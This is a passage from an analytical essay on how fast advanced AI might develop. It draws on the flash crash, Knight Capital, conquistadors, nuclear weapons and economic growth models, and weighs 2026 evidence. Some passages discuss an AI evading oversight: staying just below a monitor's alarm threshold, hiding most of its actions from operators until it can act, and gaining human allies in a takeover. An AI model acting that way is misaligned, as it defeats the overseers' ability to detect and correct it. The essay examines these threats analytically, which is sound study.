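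High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them. At one point they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about fifteen seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume, and because the fund's program set its selling pace by volume, it could sell faster even as buyers disappeared. The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent within thirteen minutes. Buy orders had dropped to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

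At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling for almost six minutes after the pause, so the market was recovering before the original selling pressure ended.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it gave traders and their programs time to enter new orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back. CME had an obvious interest in saying so, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short automatic pauses. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders ahead of slower traders.

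Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 prices. But most of these prices were back to normal by 3.08. The market might therefore have recovered without the five-second pause, though perhaps after a deeper fall.

The stock market as a whole already had a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after a large fall. Regulators had introduced it after the crash of October 1987, and its designers had a long day of panic in mind. Under the 2010 rules, a 10 per cent fall after 2.30 p.m. did not stop trading, and the market fell by slightly less than that anyway. In June 2010, about five weeks after that year's crash, regulators approved five-minute pauses for individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*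 reports that an advisory committee thought the exchange's pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Regulations can require a safeguard that a system still lacks. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that stop mistaken orders. Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, reviewed its systems and concluded that it complied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at the firm on 1 August 2012.

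Knight had installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, a program the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the program since. The new software used the same signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server sent out trade after trade without registering that the orders had been filled.

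Knight Capital's trading error turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

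Knight's staff did have time to act. From 8.01 a.m. an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring program did not display that limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

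The speed of the trading made the mistake expensive, but the delay in stopping it came mostly from the organisation. A person with authority to disconnect the servers could have ended the episode in minutes. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The firm had also had a warning, which is perhaps the most useful detail for the argument about AI. In October 2011 it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

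The regulator was slow too. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement more than fourteen months after the accident, and by then Knight had merged with another firm. It was the agency's first enforcement action under the 2010 rule.

### Crashes that nobody could watch

Most sudden price movements are much shorter than the flash crash. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched market data for crashes and spikes at the millisecond scale. They counted an event when a share's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, they found 18,520 such events lasting less than 1.5 seconds between January 2006 and February 2011, an average of about fourteen per trading day.

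Events became more common as their duration fell below human reaction times. Johnson and colleagues argue that at this point the market enters a different kind of behaviour, in which "humans lose the ability to intervene in real time" and programs react mainly to one another. In the university's announcement, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson attributes the crashes to crowding, in which programs that have become likely to follow the same strategy form a "cyber mob" and attack one part of the market together.

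The count is good evidence that automated markets do things no person could interrupt, but weaker evidence that this is dangerous. One large order can run through several prices in an instant without any crowd behavior. The economy also survived fourteen such events a day for five years, and most of them went unnoticed. Traders do not need to stop each event if all of them are small and prices soon recover.

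The idea that speed can change behaviour as well as accelerate it still matters for AI. Testing OpenAI's agents one at a time would not have revealed that they would set up a message board together. If later systems interact for the equivalent of years of work between two human inspections, people may find unfamiliar behaviour as well as faster progress.

### Brakes and opponents

People could not have reacted quickly enough during the last seconds at Chernobyl or the fifteen seconds in which traders passed 27,000 contracts back and forth. These cases support one part of the second premise, that a process can move too fast for people to correct. But Fermi's team and the Chicago exchange prepared in advance and kept control of processes that could have become too fast for them. The physicists had measured the reaction, and the exchange had installed a pause that needed no human decision.

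These comparisons favour preparing in advance, as Chan and colleagues recommend, but they do not show that anyone knows how to build an equivalent brake for AI. The Chicago pile's safety rod responded to a neutron count, and the exchange's pause responded to orders and prices, which are easy to measure. OpenAI's Control Room also needs a trigger. A monitor can count attempts to reach the internet, but nobody has a reliable measure of whether a model is hiding its goals. Chernobyl and Knight also show that a brake needs testing under the conditions in which people will use it, since in both cases an attempt to stop the trouble made it worse.

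All the losses were also bounded. The explosion at Chernobyl scattered the fuel and ended the chain reaction, though not the contamination. Immunity slowed the virus, and scientists produced vaccines within a year. Falling share prices eventually attract buyers, and exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades of 6 May. Knight could lose no more than its owners and creditors had at stake, and another company could take over its business. In every case people kept the means of repair, so we cannot use these disasters to estimate how likely an irreversible failure is. Other historical cases probably have the same limitation, because humanity has survived all of them.

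The other main difference is that neutrons, viruses and prices do not plan against the people trying to control them. A virus can evolve to spread more easily, but it cannot anticipate a lockdown and spread faster beforehand. Traders sometimes do plan ahead in this way, and one British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with orders he meant to cancel. Prosecutors said this had contributed to the flash crash. But he was trying to make money, not to disable the exchange's trading pause.

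A misaligned AI system might do something of that kind. If it knew what level triggered an alarm, it could stay just below that level until the alarm no longer mattered. A hundred successful tests would then prove much less than a hundred successful tests of a reactor's safety rods. AI systems that merely overstep their limits while pursuing a task are much more like reactors and exchanges, so good measurements and automatic stops should work reasonably well on them.

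## Comparisons with human evolution, conquest and nuclear weapons

Reactors, epidemics and markets are examples of how people cope with fast processes. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion also compare it to cases in which a sudden gain in capability determined who held power.

### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it online, and Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase produced a cleverer primate, while the second led to language, mathematics, guns and spacecraft, and gave humans control over whether chimpanzees keep their habitat. Yudkowsky infers that developers might enlarge their AI systems many times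 with modest gains, then enlarge them once more and produce a system that can overpower everyone.

Alexander calculates how little warning there would be if AI followed the same relative timetable as human evolution. Animals with brains have been evolving for about 500 million years, and chimp-like apes took about seven million of those to evolve into humans. The same fraction of AI's seven-decade history is one year. He calls the comparison forced, since there is no reason for the two processes to move at the same relative pace.

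Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. How many offspring a chimpanzee leaves depends very little on whether it can do science or build on its ancestors' discoveries. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but natural selection would not have favored them. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find such improvements early and one at a time.

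Yudkowsky partly accepted this, agreeing that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he pointed out that people can build nuclear power stations with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. He saw no reason to be confident that AI would first pass through a stage where it had most of the generality but only a tenth of the impact.

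Christiano's reply works only if developers reliably find the simple changes that evolution missed, as a commenter points out in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*. Developers don't always find such changes quickly. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues discovered that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a question raised a language model's score on one arithmetic test from 18 to 79 per cent, which showed an ability the model already had. But researchers found this prompt within about two years of the first models of that size, and it did not make those models powerful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff as a result.

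Events since the debate favour Christiano. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, though it did none of it with full autonomy. Chimpanzees never did a comparable share of human engineering work. AI could still leap ahead later if a few missing skills are holding back the rest.

Bigger brains also may not have caused the human leap. People with brains like ours lived as foragers for most of the past 300,000 years. Much of their later power came from culture, which allows each generation to start with what earlier ones learned. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this was a one-time gain with no equivalent for AI. Almost everything an ape learns dies with it, whereas developers already train AI on humanity's accumulated writing and can copy whatever it learns. His argument is weaker for what AI systems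 learn on the job, because today's models retain little of it. If millions of copies could pool their experience every day, the gain might be comparable to the one humans got from culture.

### Small forces and large empires

A modest advantage might be enough to take power. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three commanders who overturned much larger societies in the early sixteenth century.

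| Commander | Force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men and 13 horses on landing in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Seized the emperor at their first meeting |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannon than he had | Held many of the key ports by 1513 |

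The conquerors had better weapons, but their enemies could still kill them, and Cortés nearly lost everything. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had more experience of conquest and first contact. Pizarro had consulted Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. He infers that an AI system might only need to be somewhat better than its opponents at weapons, strategy and persuasion. It might not need miraculous technology or more power than the rest of the world combined.

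Matthew Barnett, who collected the definitions of takeoff, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor, which set off a civil war between his sons, and by some estimates it killed well over half the population within a few years. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

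Kokotajlo at first conceded that his argument might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to find in one of them and then graded his predictions. Cortés had effectively ruled the Aztecs through their captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. These figures are one reader's guesses, based on a nineteenth-century history. Afonso's victories are better evidence that epidemics were not essential, because no epidemic helped him.

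Historians also stress the role of local allies. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without them. The people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, first fought the Spaniards, then gave them food, shelter and tens of thousands of warriors. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital, alongside between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

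Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that conquest is largely diplomacy and that each victory attracts allies for the next. Tlaxcala's leaders had sensible reasons to join Cortés. Victorious cities in the region usually collected tribute and let others govern themselves, so the leaders did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. People could make a similar mistake with an AI system that helped them defeat a rival. The historians' point about allies makes it less likely that a small force could win by itself, but it also suggests that an AI system might not have to win alone.

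Afonso also fell short of conquering the Indian Ocean. He took ports rather than empires, and he failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his competitors. Jason Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. On this account, a small advantage was enough to gain a foothold but not to overpower a strong and united opponent.

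The Spaniards took much longer to gain full control than the famous dates of the conquest suggest. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with "stunning rapidity". They secured the Inca lands only in 1572 and captured the last independent Maya city only in 1697, and for a long time they governed through local nobles. Kokotajlo replies that the important moment is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, which could be long before the invaders control every village.

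This is the right test for an irreversible failure, but even by it Peru did not fall immediately. In 1536, four years after Pizarro seized the emperor, a new Inca ruler led a revolt that destroyed four Spanish relief columns and besieged the old capital, Cuzco. The Incas had time to understand what had gone wrong and try again, but they still lost.

### The atomic bomb and the American monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden leap in technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as strong as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as strong. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump is about eleven doublings, compared with two in the previous thousand years. AI Impacts estimates that the bomb arrived about seven thousand years ahead of the trend.

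Yudkowsky concludes from this that a transformative invention can arrive without a slightly worse version coming first to warn people. Grace suggests several reasons for the leap. A bomb needs a critical mass to sustain its chain reaction, so half the uranium does not produce half the explosion. Fission was also a new source of energy, and physicists discovered it when governments were ready to spend enormous sums on a weapon. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI also attracts enormous spending, but companies have been selling weaker versions for years, and nobody has shown that general intelligence has anything like a critical mass.

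The leap was smaller by other measures. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. America could already destroy cities without the atomic bomb. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers carrying ordinary incendiaries killed roughly as many people in Tokyo in one night as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima that August, though the atomic bomb needed only one aeroplane.

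The atomic bomb also did not make the United States ruler of the world. The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. When it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British supplied the city by air. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the West should use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but the American government never issued such an ultimatum.

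The United States may have been unable to dominate other countries during its nuclear monopoly. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Or it may have been unwilling, because its leaders and voters did not want another war. If the monopoly was too weak, the case is weak evidence of what would happen with a stronger advantage. If American leaders chose restraint, people would have to hope that whoever controlled the most powerful AI would choose it too.

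A short lead in AI might also grow into a decisive one, because AI can help to build its successor. The American lead in atomic weapons could not grow this way, since bombs do not design better bombs. But secrets can leak in both cases. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, although American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Spies had helped Soviet designers copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. A spy who stole an AI model's files would have the finished product as well as the design.

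### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson draws his comparison from the history of the whole economy. He divides that history into long periods of roughly steady growth, called growth modes, each with much faster growth than the one before. The table gives his approximate doubling times for world output.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
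| Farming | 900 years | About 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| A possible next mode, if the speed-up is similar | Three weeks to three months | 60 to 280 times |

Hanson argues from this that extremely fast growth has precedents. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he expected change to spread through many inventions and firms, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Even so, almost no legislature could respond in time if the doubling time were three weeks. Industrialization also gave some countries great power over others, although no single company conquered the rest.

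The forecast rests on only two speed-ups. Nobody measured world output when farming began, so researchers estimate it from rough guesses about population and living standards. A single smoothly accelerating curve can also fit much the same figures, and it has no separate modes and therefore no next mode to predict.

Smooth curves have misled people too. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and when the date passed last month, a little over eight billion people were alive. Grace found a similar pattern in the size of British warships, which for two centuries followed a curve that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. The steamship *Great Eastern* appeared about ten years before that date, and by many measures nobody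 built a larger ship for the next forty years.

### How often technology leaps

A base rate, meaning how often leaps happen across many technologies, should depend less on the choice of example. AI Impacts tried to provide one, measuring each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of ten years or more and classed jumps of at least a hundred years as large. It called a jump robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

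A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Most came from sparse or irregular data. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

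Four of the ten events set records for sending people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic. Several of the ten involved a threshold. Early aeroplanes improved steadily but could not fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, so they had no effect on the record for crossing it. When one had the range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this.

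Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. A jump on one AI benchmark might likewise come with little improvement in overall ability.

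Jumps often came at the start of a period of faster progress. The growth rate changed sharply in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The two AI trends in the survey, chess programs and image recognition, had no jumps equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

About 32 per cent of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point. This is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a big jump. He guessed that about four of these, or 8 per cent of the total, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. A reply suggested that even this might be too high.

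The survey's figures imply different chances of a large, robust jump in AI, depending on whether one counts years or new data points. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, which gives a 0.1 per cent chance in any one year. They also made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. If there are ten new AI records a year, and each has a 1.4 per cent chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one within a year is about 13 per cent, more than a hundred times the first estimate.

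Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If effective computing doubles every 3.7 months, a thousandfold gain overnight equals only about three years of progress at that rate. The survey's method would not count it as even a moderate jump, but it could matter more than any other event in the history of AI. A low base rate of discontinuities is therefore weak evidence that people would have time to respond.

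### Choosing the cases

Alexander calls this kind of argument by an old name, "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky cites the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano responds with the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, ships and computers. Alexander adds that one could call AI slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

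Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked convenient cases. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and found Afonso in about twenty minutes. Making that prediction first was better than choosing all three cases afterwards, but he was still looking for successes. Asked about failures, he estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and four survived. In 1578 the king of Portugal invaded Morocco with a far larger army than Afonso ever had, but he lost the army and was killed in a single day. To estimate how often small forces win, a researcher would have to list every attempt before looking at the results.

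One well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens, but it doesn't establish how likely AI is to do the same. Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor shows that a small group can sometimes seize the centre of a huge state, and the atomic bomb shows that a technology can jump thousands of years ahead of its trend.

In *New report*, a 2013 outline of his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recommended looking for underlying causes instead of historical parallels, though he kept using the chimpanzee example for years. A comparison can still help if it suggests a cause to look for in AI. The transatlantic flight suggests looking for a threshold, such as the last few research tasks that AI cannot do. Human evolution suggests looking for simple improvements that developers have overlooked. Tlaxcala suggests asking who might help an AI system gain power and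 what they would expect in return.

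## The case for a gradual transition and whether it would be safer

Developers can usually build a weak version of a machine before a strong one. If the weak version is already useful, the world starts to change before the strong one exists, and people can learn from the change while they still have time. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting AI to develop this way.

### Weaker versions first

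Christiano's argument comes from his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds and has four steps.

1. A weaker version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first.
2. The weaker version already has much of the effect of the stronger one.
3. Developers want AI to be useful, so they put the weaker version to work as soon as they can.
4. By the time extremely powerful AI exists, somewhat less powerful AI has therefore already transformed the economy.

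He expected weaker AI to make the economy grow by perhaps 50 per cent a year before stronger AI could make it grow by 100 per cent. He thought years would separate the two, not months or decades. For this reason, his test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. It should likewise double in eight years before it doubles in two.

The table shows one path that passes the test.

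| Years from the start | World output | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 4 | 2 | 4 years |
| 6 | 4 | 2 years |
| 7 | 8 | 1 year |

The European Union began to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI 44 months after the release of ChatGPT. If governments started an equally slow response in year 0, it would take effect just before the end of the first doubling of output, about three years before output reached eight times its original level. If they waited until the first doubling was complete, the response would take effect eight months after output reached that level.

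Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, and the mediocre systems should already speed up research a little. For this reason, a smooth takeoff might reach powerful AI sooner than a sudden one. Suppose ten years of human research remain. If AI gives no help until the work is finished, the work takes ten years. If AI doubles the original pace after two years and quadruples the original pace after four, the work takes five years.

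*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have longer to prepare.

Christiano also answered the objection that businesses would adopt very capable AI much faster than weak AI, because the capable AI could fit itself into an office much as a new employee does. Weak AI might then still be in trials when strong AI arrived and took over the work. He replied that AI of intermediate ability should take an intermediate time to adopt. He admitted that nuclear weapons were a large exception to his general argument. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

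### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson had argued for a gradual transition ten years earlier, for a different reason. He expected AI to develop as machines did during the Industrial Revolution, when many people improved many machines over decades and each improvement made others possible. He expected this because he thought a mind's abilities came mostly from a huge stock of detailed knowledge and specialised tools, and much less from one brilliant design.

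If he is right, no project can easily leave the others behind. Suppose each innovation makes AI 2 per cent more capable. A company then needs 35 of them to double its system's capability. If it can invent only a few itself, it must buy or copy the rest, and its competitors can copy the ones it invents.

Yudkowsky thought a better design could replace much of that accumulated knowledge. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and using none of the knowledge people had built up over centuries of study. After three days of training it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Hanson answered that success at one narrow task is weak evidence of how many tools a mind needs to do everything.

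Language models have since given each side some support. One general method now produces systems that can program, translate and answer medical questions, whereas Hanson expected progress to be more piecemeal. But no company has gained a large lead over all its rivals. Even a lead of a few months would matter much more, though, if the leader's research suddenly sped up.

### The pace of institutions

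The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of progress in AI laboratories matters much less than both sides of that debate suppose. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They divide the process into invention of new methods, innovation in useful products, adoption by particular people or firms, and diffusion through society. A breakthrough in invention does not remove the delays in the later stages.

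Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The large gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to learn all this by experiment, industry by industry.

Safety causes further delay. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Self-driving cars, much like game-playing programs, improve through a loop: better driving brings more experience, which improves their driving further.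 A game program can go through that loop in hours, but cars have needed more than two decades because their mistakes kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing the number of people who have tried AI with the amount of work it does. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a 2025 guide to their essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

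From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy AI, so companies, courts and regulators have many chances to shape its effects however fast the laboratories go. This is an objection to linking very fast progress with irreversible failure. Even if AI systems improved their own design, Narayanan and Kapoor expect external limits to remain, such as the need to run experiments, get permission and gain people's trust.

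They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He does not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work.

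The accidents of 2026 are evidence against the view that risk comes mainly from deployment. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased research model, which no customer or regulator had to approve before it could do harm. A company that uses its own AI for its own research also avoids most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it needs no customers and no new factory layout. Sarma and colleagues discuss this possibility in their RAND report. If AI advanced quickly inside companies while the economy changed slowly, outsiders would see little of this progress until the companies decided to release something.

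### Yudkowsky's replies to Christiano

Yudkowsky mostly accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first, but he rejects the claim that they already have much of its effect. In his exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he observed that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 per cent slower than their successful aeroplane. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. He also asked where to find the company that had 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

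Effects can also change sharply at a threshold even if ability rises smoothly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious because they would probably catch it, but a slightly better system that could hide everything might act immediately. Alexander illustrates the point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the same rate of progress transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

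Yudkowsky also thought the weaker AI might not reach the market in time. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would hardly matter. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until the end. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to be slow, but they think this will spread out AI's effects. Yudkowsky thinks it will hold back the mild effects that could have served as a warning, while an AI powerful enough to take over will act without permission.

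The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* adds that output can jump even if AI improves steadily and nobody holds it back. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent.

| Year | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 104 | 4% |
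| 2 | 116 | 12% |
| 3 | 209 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,112 | 432% |

The AI part grows at a constant rate throughout, but for two years the economy as a whole has only a modest boom. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, because when output starts its first one-year doubling, soon after year 2, it is only about a quarter higher than four years earlier. The calculation assumes that AI's output simply adds to everything else. The effect would show up sooner if AI made other workers more productive from the beginning, and the later growth would be much slower if AI needed scarce human work to be useful.

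Yudkowsky's replies cast doubt on Christiano's prediction, but they also make Yudkowsky's own prediction harder to test. If output stays on trend until a catastrophe, ordinary growth this year is no evidence against his view. It is also little evidence for his view, because people who expect nothing dramatic predict ordinary growth too.

### Evidence from 2026

AI models improved startlingly fast in 2026. In March, the nonprofit ARC Prize launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all its puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

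Gradual improvement can produce what looks like a leap, such as a rise from almost nothing to most of the marks in eight months. Designers of such tests look for tasks that current models fail, so a new test starts near zero even when the models have been improving for years. Models may also pass a threshold at which many of the tasks become possible together, as in Alexander's example.

Scores have risen less on tests that are closer to paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, a sixfold improvement that still left the best system failing at about five projects in six.

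The economy changed even less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3 per cent. The gain is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effects of the stock-market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures measure the effects of the investment boom, so they are weak evidence of how useful AI is. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

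AI has advanced furthest in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade somebody to use it.

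This comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI's capability rose sharply and the economy hardly changed. They can also cite their own tests in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which describes a widening gap between tasks with answers that a computer can check and open-ended ones. In one test, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. But Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is about how AI's effects spread through society. The lack of economic change is much weaker evidence about what happens inside laboratories, where METR found models improving about twice as fast as before.

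Events have supported the first step of Christiano's argument but, so far, not the second. Companies have sold a long series of weaker AI systems, each somewhat better than the last, and AI began to help with AI research well before it could do all of that work. But the economic effect of these systems has been far smaller than he expected to see shortly before very powerful AI. Either very powerful AI is still many years away, or it will arrive without the economic warning he predicted.

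If powerful AI is near, little time is left for that warning. World output has been growing by about 3 per cent a year. To double over the four years ending in December 2028, it would have to grow by about 37 per cent in each of the next two years. If AI started doubling output every year before then, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's test.

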